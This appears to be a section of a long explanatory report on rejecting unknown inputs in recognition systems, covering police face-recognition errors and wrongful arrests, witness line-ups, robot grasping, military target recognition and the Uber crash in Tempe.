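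A stricter threshold was bound to reject some correct matches, as the calibration example showed. But the number of searches that return a candidate is a poor measure of that loss, because it counts right and wrong candidates together. To judge the change, the police needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the records to assess how well their searches worked.

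One threshold also can't give two groups the same FPIR if strangers in one group get higher scores. A different encoder may narrow the gap. The Home Office plans to replace the Cognitec algorithm with one from Idemia, which the department describes as highly accurate and free of bias in independent testing, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

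The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

### From a search to a wrongful arrest

In the United States, when a wrong match leads to an arrest, a witness has often identified the matched person first. Police put that person's photograph in a line-up, usually with five photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks the suspect, the police may make an arrest. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness mistakenly picked them.

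One of them is Robert Williams, who was arrested in Detroit. The search compared a picture from a shop's security camera with about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. The examiner used their own judgement to choose the picture of Williams, which the software had ranked ninth.

In Porcha Woodruff's case, also in Detroit, the search returned an old booking photograph. Police then put an old driving-licence photograph of her in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when the crime took place, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. The court later dismissed the charges.

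Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson, also on the list, became suspects in investigations in the Jacksonville area of Florida. The software reportedly rated Dillon a 93 per cent match. In a gallery of millions, several people may score 93 against the same picture, and at most one of them can be the right person, so the score does not mean there was a 93 per cent chance that the man in the picture was Dillon.

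A face recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest even without a line-up. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after face recognition linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Police could have looked for such records before arresting her.

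Argueta and colleagues also cite a 2026 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to police reliance on face recognition. This is a minimum, because it includes only cases that came to light. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a search. Britain has had cases too. The campaign group Big Brother Watch mentions Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden who had to go to court.

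### Line-ups built from a large gallery

When police use a line-up to test a match against a witness's memory, an innocent suspect may resemble the culprit more than the fillers do, because the search selected the suspect for looking like the culprit. Argueta and colleagues tested whether this effect grows with the size of the gallery.

In the experiment, 104 students viewed booking photographs of black men. Each student studied a photograph of a "culprit", then sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that did not. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six line-up photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit.

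Some line-ups contained the culprit. In the others, another man took his place. This was the man an ArcFace encoder ranked as most similar to the culprit in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All line-ups for a given culprit used the same five fillers, who came from positions 21 to 25 in the similarity ranking. The table gives the percentage of line-ups with each outcome.

| Suspect in the line-up | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
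|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9 | 14.7 | 30.4 |
| Top match from 500 images | 8.2 | 32.2 | 59.6 |
| Top match from 5,000 images | 8.7 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Top match from 24,000 images | 20.2 | 42.3 | 37.5 |

With the largest gallery, students picked the innocent suspect in a fifth of line-ups and each filler in about 8.5 per cent on average, so they were more than twice as likely to choose the suspect as the average filler. With the gallery of 500, they picked the suspect only slightly more often than the average filler.

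These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a person picked by a witness is to be guilty. Suppose the top match is the culprit half the time. If the witness picks the top match, the odds that he is guilty rise to 54.9 to 8.2 with the smallest gallery, or 87 per cent. With the largest gallery, they rise to 54.9 to 20.2, or 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of the people identified would be innocent.

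The study is small, and its results for the largest gallery are based on the top matches for six culprits. Two of those six were not culprits in the first phase, so the study did not compare the galleries on exactly the same faces. The students' choices also were not independent, because each student saw several line-ups.

The top match's average similarity to the culprit rose from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, then to 0.41 when it grew about fivefold again. Gallery size alone may not explain the larger second increase, which is another reason for caution. The largest gallery came from a later version of the photograph collection, and some men might appear in it under two identities, so an apparent lookalike could be the culprit himself.

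Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence in a wrong choice was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 out of 10 for the three galleries, from smallest to largest. The difference between the smallest and the largest could easily be due to chance.

Real searches may produce more convincing lookalikes, since the database in the Williams case was about 2,000 times as large as the study's largest gallery. But a trained examiner usually chooses the suspect from the list, and might reject some of the lookalikes that the experiment put straight into the line-up.

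### How well reviewers catch wrong matches

Experiments suggest that examiners catch some wrong matches but miss many. Argueta and colleagues describe one in which professional examiners compared a picture with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million. They made the correct match about 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, longer lists of candidates led examiners to make more false identifications and fewer correct ones.

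A better algorithm can make the examiner's task harder. Another study found that people reviewing candidates from a newer, more accurate algorithm made fewer correct choices when the right person was on the list, and fewer correct rejections when that person was not. The newer algorithm's lists contained closer lookalikes. Someone checking the workbench recogniser would have the same problem. If a better encoder no longer matches drills to hairdryers, the reviewer is left with only the impact drivers, which are the hardest to tell from drills.

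Reviewers must also understand what a match means. Under British police guidance, a match is intelligence that officers must confirm with other evidence. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* warns that some less experienced investigators did not always understand this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately.

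A Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database suggests the same. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Only 13 per cent of eligible users responded, so the results may not represent the rest.

### The arguments for and against

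Police argue for face recognition mainly on the grounds that it is fast and leads to arrests that might not otherwise have happened. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifications that used to take about 14 days typically took minutes. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on pictures from the bus and elsewhere and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life. Searches can also help identify missing or dead people, and they reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the press.

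The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and that more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Of more than 1,400 people arrested since the force began using the technology, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. These figures show that many of the arrests were well founded, but not how many of the same people the police would have found by other means.

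Big Brother Watch accepts that investigative searches may have a place if the law limits them in the same way as DNA and fingerprints. It objects to using an algorithm with known bias, to searching custody photographs that the police should have deleted, and to poor records of who was searched for and why. The inspectors confirmed that some photographs due for deletion had remained searchable.

Other objections would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, because they concern how much surveillance a society should accept in return for the arrests. Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre questioned whether scanning more than a million faces is proportionate in a democratic society. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* compares the number of scans to about 45 per cent of the state's population, although many people must have walked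 past more than once.

Investigative searches seem to have weaker controls than live recognition, though live recognition attracts more public controversy. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited both uses in London and made three urgent recommendations, all about investigative searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

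### Requiring independent evidence

An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 addresses the main weakness in the American cases. If police use face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a line-up unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Guidelines from the American Psychological Association similarly recommend that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before putting that person in a line-up. No US federal law sets such a requirement for face recognition.

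The other evidence must be able to show that the match is wrong. Phone records, a payment or an alibi can do this because they can distinguish between two people who look identical. A second officer who compares the same two photographs, or a witness who remembers the culprit's face, relies on the same resemblance that caused the software's error. Their agreement therefore adds less than it seems to, as does agreement between ten similar encoders that make the same mistakes.

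Suppose again that a match has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and police then find that the suspect's phone was near the scene at the time of the crime. If this would be true of 80 per cent of culprits but only 1 per cent of innocent lookalikes, the chance that the match is right rises to almost 99 per cent. In the line-up study, a witness's choice raised the chance only to 73 per cent with the largest gallery. The phone evidence would raise it much less if the lookalike lived next door to the scene, because an innocent person's phone would then be there too.

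Rules of this kind work only if someone checks that investigators follow them. British forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council showed that 22 forces had sent incomplete returns or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced a new law and an independent watchdog that would have the power to pause deployments.

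### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Even a reviewer who catches the mistake may not prevent the harm. In October 2025, a camera-based weapon detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's empty crisp packet as a gun and sent the alert to people for review. The detector had no gallery, so the case provides no evidence about matching or enrolment.

The school district's safety staff looked at the pictures, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers arrived, ordered the 16-year-old to the ground and handcuffed him before they found the packet.

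The reviewers had made the right decision, but the principal had received the alert separately and had not received the cancellation. An operator who sends a recogniser's matches to several people therefore needs to send corrections to all of them and delay any serious action until the review is complete.

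## When a machine acts on the match: robots, vehicles and military target recognition

In the Baltimore County case, the false alert passed through several people before armed officers responded. A robot arm or a driverless car may act on a name in a fraction of a second, before anyone can check it. Testing whether rejection helps here requires counting wrong actions, but most of the relevant studies run stored pictures through a recogniser and count wrong names. A 2026 study of robot grasping is an exception because it measured what the robot did.

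### Robots that reject and then learn

A robot in a home or workshop keeps encountering objects that were not in its training data. In *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, Meyer and Drummond (2019) warned that confidently misnaming an object could lead directly to a harmful action. Their recogniser stored the embeddings of all its training images, much like a gallery, and answered "unknown" if the nearest one was too far from the query.

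The recogniser was tested on photographs of cars, flowers and birds, with half the classes in each collection known and half unknown. Its AUROC was 0.90 for cars, 0.91 for flowers and 0.80 for birds. Using an ordinary classifier's highest class probability as the score gave 0.83, 0.85 and 0.73. With a fixed threshold and equal numbers of known and unknown pictures, the recogniser gave the right answer for 80 per cent of cars, 84 per cent of flowers and 68 per cent of birds. A robot that acted on every answer would have been wrong about nearly a third of the birds.

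The robot was also meant to learn the new classes by asking a person to label a few pictures. To choose them, Meyer and Drummond gave each unlabelled picture u a ratio:

r(u) = Σ e^(−d²/2σ²) over the other unlabelled pictures / Σ e^(−d²/2σ²) over the labelled pictures

Here d is the distance from u to each picture, and σ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and a hairdryer photograph has five other unlabelled hairdryer pictures at distance 1 and one labelled picture at distance 2. Its ratio is 3.03/0.135, or about 22. A picture of an odd object, with one unlabelled and one labelled picture both at distance 3, has a ratio of 1. The robot asks about the hairdryer first, because one label will probably apply to several pictures.

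The method would rarely request a label for an impact driver. With twenty labelled drills and five unlabelled impact drivers, all at distance 1, the ratio is only 0.25. This way of learning therefore misses lookalikes, as does the open-world loop described earlier.

With fewer than 10 per cent of the car pictures labelled, this selection method beat the next-best one by an average of 16.3 per cent. A computer simulated the human labellers by supplying the correct label each time. The network needed further training after it received the new labels, and no robot acted on any of the names.

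*Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2020) extended work that began with Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier. They trained the network to keep each class close to its mean, and gave each class its own distance limit. They learned the limits from images not used to train the network, balancing the risk of wrongly rejecting images of the class against that of wrongly accepting images of other classes. They also tested offline, on image collections that included everyday objects.

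Their decision rule can mistake an unknown lookalike for a known object, because it returns "unknown" only if the query lies outside the limits of every class, and otherwise returns the nearest class. Suppose an impact driver is 0.12 from the drill mean, just outside the drill limit of 0.10. If the gallery also has a varied class of toys with a limit of 0.60, and the impact driver is 0.55 from the toy mean, the rule doesn't reject it. The robot then labels it a drill, which is still the nearest class. Checking only the limit of the nearest class would prevent this error.

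### Grasping from a stored template

Zhu, He and Harder (2026), in *RAGrasp*, applied the gallery idea to an action. Their robot stores templates, which are pictures of objects with a mark showing where and how to grip them. When it sees an object on the table, it works as follows:

1. Separate the object from the background. If the outline fails a quality check, the robot abandons the attempt.
2. Align the outline with that of every template and shortlist the closest fits.
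3. Compare DINOv2 features and pick the most similar template on the shortlist.
4. Transfer the grip from the template to the object, then adjust it so that the two jaws close on opposite edges.
5. Grasp the object and lift it.

The robot can decline in the first step but not in the third, where there is no minimum similarity and it always uses the best template on the shortlist. A later confidence check only determines which of two methods the robot uses to transfer the grip. If the matching image details are unreliable, the robot uses the outlines and still attempts the grasp.

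A trial counted as a success if the robot lifted the object by 20 centimetres and held it for 10 seconds. The robot succeeded with all 20 objects that had a template and with 19 of 20 that did not. It can therefore safely pick up an object that is unknown to this gallery, because it needs a suitable grip rather than the right name, and a marker pen's template may provide a suitable grip for a screwdriver.

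In another set of trials, Zhu and colleagues examined what happens as the best available template becomes less suitable. They grouped 45 attempts by how much the object's outline overlapped with the best-fitting template's, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Overlap with the best-fitting template | Successful grasps | Failed grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 2 |
| Below 0.5 | 9 | 6 |

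The robot calculates the outlines' fit before it moves, so it could refuse to grasp any object with a fit below 0.5. In these trials, that rule would have cut the failures from nine to three, but it would also have prevented nine successful grasps. The rule would be worthwhile only if a failed grasp were more than one and a half times as bad as missing a successful one, which is probably true for a glass flask but probably not for a plastic cup.

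This is a calculation from published results, because Zhu and colleagues did not test such a rule. The groups are also small, and a difference as large as the one between the top and bottom groups would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

A trial's success depends only on whether the object stayed in the gripper for 10 seconds. It would count as a success even if the robot matched a soldering iron to a screwdriver template and gripped it by the hot end. A robot that must fetch a particular object, or handle a dangerous one in a particular way, needs a test that also checks what it picked up.

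The same limitation affects how the robot learns. After a successful grasp, it can store the new picture and grip as a template. Without this step, the success rate fell to 18 of 20 for objects with templates and 16 of 20 for those without. Lifting the object tests the grip independently, so this is safer than letting a recogniser enrol its own answers. However, the lift does not test whether the object was named correctly, so a gallery that stored names in the same way could still fill up with mislabelled objects.

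### Published error rates for military targets

Automatic target recognition is the military term for software that finds and names vehicles, aircraft or other objects in sensor images. A false acceptance could label a civilian vehicle as a military one. Three offline studies tested rejection on such images.

In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017) trained a network on radar images of three types of armoured vehicle. They tested it on 588 images of those types and 548 images of two other types, a self-propelled gun and a truck. The network had no gallery and rejected an image if no class probability reached a threshold.

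They compared ordinary training with two versions that added a loss on the embeddings. One added contrastive loss and the other added center loss, which only pulls images of each class together. The last column below gives the share of unlisted vehicles that the network accepted when it accepted 90 per cent of listed ones. The middle column comes from a separate test in which all ten vehicle types were known.

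| Training | Ten known types named correctly | Unlisted vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 91.4% | 56.1% |
| With center loss | 98.2% | 39.9% |
| With contrastive loss | 98.2% | 20.5% |

The two added losses gave the same accuracy on known vehicles, but one accepted about twice as many unlisted vehicles as the other, so closed-set accuracy was again not enough to tell which system was better at rejection.

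Even the best version accepted about 112 of the 548 unlisted images. If only 50 of 1,000 vehicles in an area were of listed types, at the same rates it would accept 45 listed vehicles and about 195 unlisted ones. About four in five accepted vehicles would therefore have the wrong name. The rate could be very different for other unlisted vehicles, because the test included only two unlisted types.

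*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary and thermal pictures of eight vehicle types, including a pickup and a sport vehicle. In each test, five types were known and three unknown. The system has a main classifier, plus a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main classifier picks the most likely type, and the system accepts it only if the yes-or-no classifier for that type gives a score above 0.9.

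Across all distances combined, the AUROC was 0.949 for ordinary pictures and 0.929 for thermal ones. Rejection became less reliable as the vehicles became smaller in the image. Between 1,000 and 3,000 metres, the AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.920 for ordinary pictures and from 0.963 to 0.875 for thermal ones.

The system gave the right answer for about 86 per cent of pictures, counting "unknown" as the right answer for the three unknown types. Safaei and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were false rejections, where the system called a known vehicle unknown, and how many were false acceptances, where it named an unknown one. If every type had the same number of pictures, the errors could all have been false rejections, with no wrong names, or all false acceptances, with about 37 per cent of the unknown vehicles named. These two cases would have very different consequences for a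 machine that acts on the name.

Saeed, Atif and colleagues (2024) came closest to studying a gallery-based recogniser in *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition*. They trained an encoder with a triplet loss on satellite and aerial pictures of aircraft, then stored five reference embeddings for each known type. The system rejects a query whose average distance to the nearest references exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using one group of aircraft types and tested it on 16 types that the encoder had never seen. They enrolled 13 of those 16 types and left out the other three.

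The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a given answer that is right) with recall (the share of the relevant cases that get that answer). A perfect score is 1. The best encoder scored 0.936 for separating known from unknown aircraft and 0.861 for naming the type, but only about 0.72 on the unknown aircraft alone. With that score, it could have accepted as known anywhere from none of the unknown aircraft, if many of its "unknown" answers were wrong, to 44 per cent of them, if every "unknown" answer was right.

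The threshold also came from the Youden index, which may not suit the task because it gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of the harm each error does. The index picks the threshold with the largest difference between the share of unknown aircraft rejected and the share of known aircraft rejected.

Saeed and colleagues also found that the public collection they started with had identical pictures in both the training and test sets, sometimes under different names. Classifiers reached a perfect F1 score on this collection, but the best score on a less contaminated version was 0.84. Twelve specialists, including pilots, then helped correct the labels. Accuracy figures from the original collection could therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

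### Objects that never reach the recogniser

The recognition tests above used pictures already centred on an object. In use, a detector trained on a fixed list of classes may treat any other object as background, so the recogniser never receives it and cannot label it "unknown". FPIR does not count this failure, because no search takes place.

Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, measured the problem with driving in mind, but tested on everyday photographs. They labelled 1,853 objects that belonged to none of the detector's 80 classes. The detector's confidence scores for these objects largely overlapped with its scores for background. A threshold strict enough to remove the background would therefore also remove many of the unknown objects.

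As a remedy, they trained a small model to estimate whether a region contains any object at all, whatever its class. The best version found 39.2 per cent of the unknown objects, while four earlier methods found between 9.6 and 37.6 per cent. It also mislabelled unknown objects as a known class 308 times, compared with at least 881 times for each of the others. The 39.2 per cent is an average over looser and stricter requirements for how well the detector's box fits the object, so the detector may have located some of the objects counted as missed but outlined them poorly.

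A recogniser's low FPIR can hide a poor detector. Suppose 1,000 unknown objects appear, the detector passes on 392 of them, and the recogniser has an FPIR of 5 per cent. The machine gets about 20 wrong names and 372 "unknown" answers. It gets no answer for the other 608 objects and behaves as if they weren't there.

Ready-made detectors also perform poorly on military scenes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so no detector could have trained on it.

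The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, yet the best one had an average precision of 29.3 per cent. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections, and here a detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the correct one by at least half. No detector reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air under a stricter measure of overlap. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results from the air but made them worse from the ground.

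Some of these errors would matter little in practice. For example, a box drawn around a tank can fail the overlap test because it leaves out the gun barrel. The test was easier than real use in other ways. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class, so a detector was not penalised if it could not tell a van from a tank. They note that a person would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. The study did not test rejection or any action based on a detection.

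A robot at a fixed table can find unknown objects more easily. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) trained a network to reconstruct pictures of their robot's empty table. When something is on the table, the network reconstructs the scene without it, and the difference between the original picture and the reconstruction shows where the object is. This works for objects of any class because the network only has to learn what the table looks like.

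A second network then names each object, choosing from about 43,000 English nouns. The complete system had an average precision of 47.1 per cent, or 59.0 per cent when it had a list of possible classes. This gain suggests that naming caused many of the errors. The pictures came from the robot's own cameras, but the scores measure only detection and naming, not how well the robot handled the objects.

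The operator of the workbench recogniser could use the same approach to find both hairdryers and impact drivers. The recogniser might still label an impact driver as a drill, but it would at least receive a picture of the tool. A car cannot rely on this approach because the road ahead keeps changing.

### When "unknown" is not a safe answer

A rejection prevents harm only if the machine's next action is safe, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

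The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as "other", and changed the label several more times, including to "bicycle" but never to "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

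The software had no gallery, so the crash provides no evidence about matching. It does show the danger of a careless default, in this case the assumption that an unclassified object would stay where it was. "Other" was a reasonable label for a combination of person and bicycle that the software could not classify, but that assumption led to the harm. Combining frames would have helped only if the software had kept the object's history when its label changed.

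The car also had a safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and the board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. After detecting that a collision was imminent, the software delayed its response for a second to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. Better labels alone might therefore not have prevented the crash.

The aircraft study by Saeed and colleagues introduces a different unsafe default by describing known aircraft as "friend" and unknown ones as "foe". A rejected aircraft could be an airliner missing from the gallery, or an enrolled type in a poor picture. A matched aircraft may not be friendly, because opposing sides can fly the same type.

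If a machine acted on these labels, a stricter threshold could make it more dangerous, because each extra false rejection would label a friend as a "foe". The usual advice to be strict when wrong names have serious consequences assumes that an "unknown" result leads to a harmless action.

The next table gives invented examples of unsafe and safer responses to an unknown object.

| Machine | Unsafe response | Safer response |
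|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm | Drop it in the scrap bin | Leave it and call a person |
| Robot that stores gas cylinders | Treat it as empty | Treat it as full until someone checks |
| Delivery vehicle | Assume that it will not move | Keep tracking it, slow down and leave room |
| Aircraft identification display | Label it "foe" | Show "no match" and take no action |

In each case, the safer response is acceptable for any object that the unknown one could plausibly be. It also uses information that doesn't depend on the object's label. A vehicle can measure an object's position and speed without knowing what it is, and should keep those measurements when the label changes.

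A moving machine may have no completely safe response to an object it doesn't recognise. Zhang and colleagues mention emergency stops as a common fallback for driverless vehicles, but a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. False rejections would trigger the same stops, so a vehicle that often failed to recognise ordinary objects could itself become a hazard. Chow's rule also justifies accepting weaker matches when rejection is harmful, so making the default action safer is then more useful than adjusting the threshold.

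### Comparing actions with and without rejection

None of these studies compared a machine's wrong actions with and without a rejection rule. The offline tests show that rejection can prevent some misidentifications, and the grasping results suggest that refusing poor matches would prevent some failures. Neither shows how much harm a working machine would avoid, because that also depends on missed objects and on what the machine does after a rejection.

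A direct test would use the same robot, objects and gallery throughout, and switch the rejection rule on or off at random. The researchers would fix the threshold beforehand and count wrong actions, useful actions that the rule prevented, and any harm from the default response. They would also have to count objects that the robot never detected.

Such a test needs far more trials than the 20 per condition in the main grasping comparison. The researchers would need nearly 600 trials with the rejection rule and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong actions from 5 to 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. As in the offline tests, the unknown objects should include lookalikes such as the impact driver, or the rule will seem more effective than it is.
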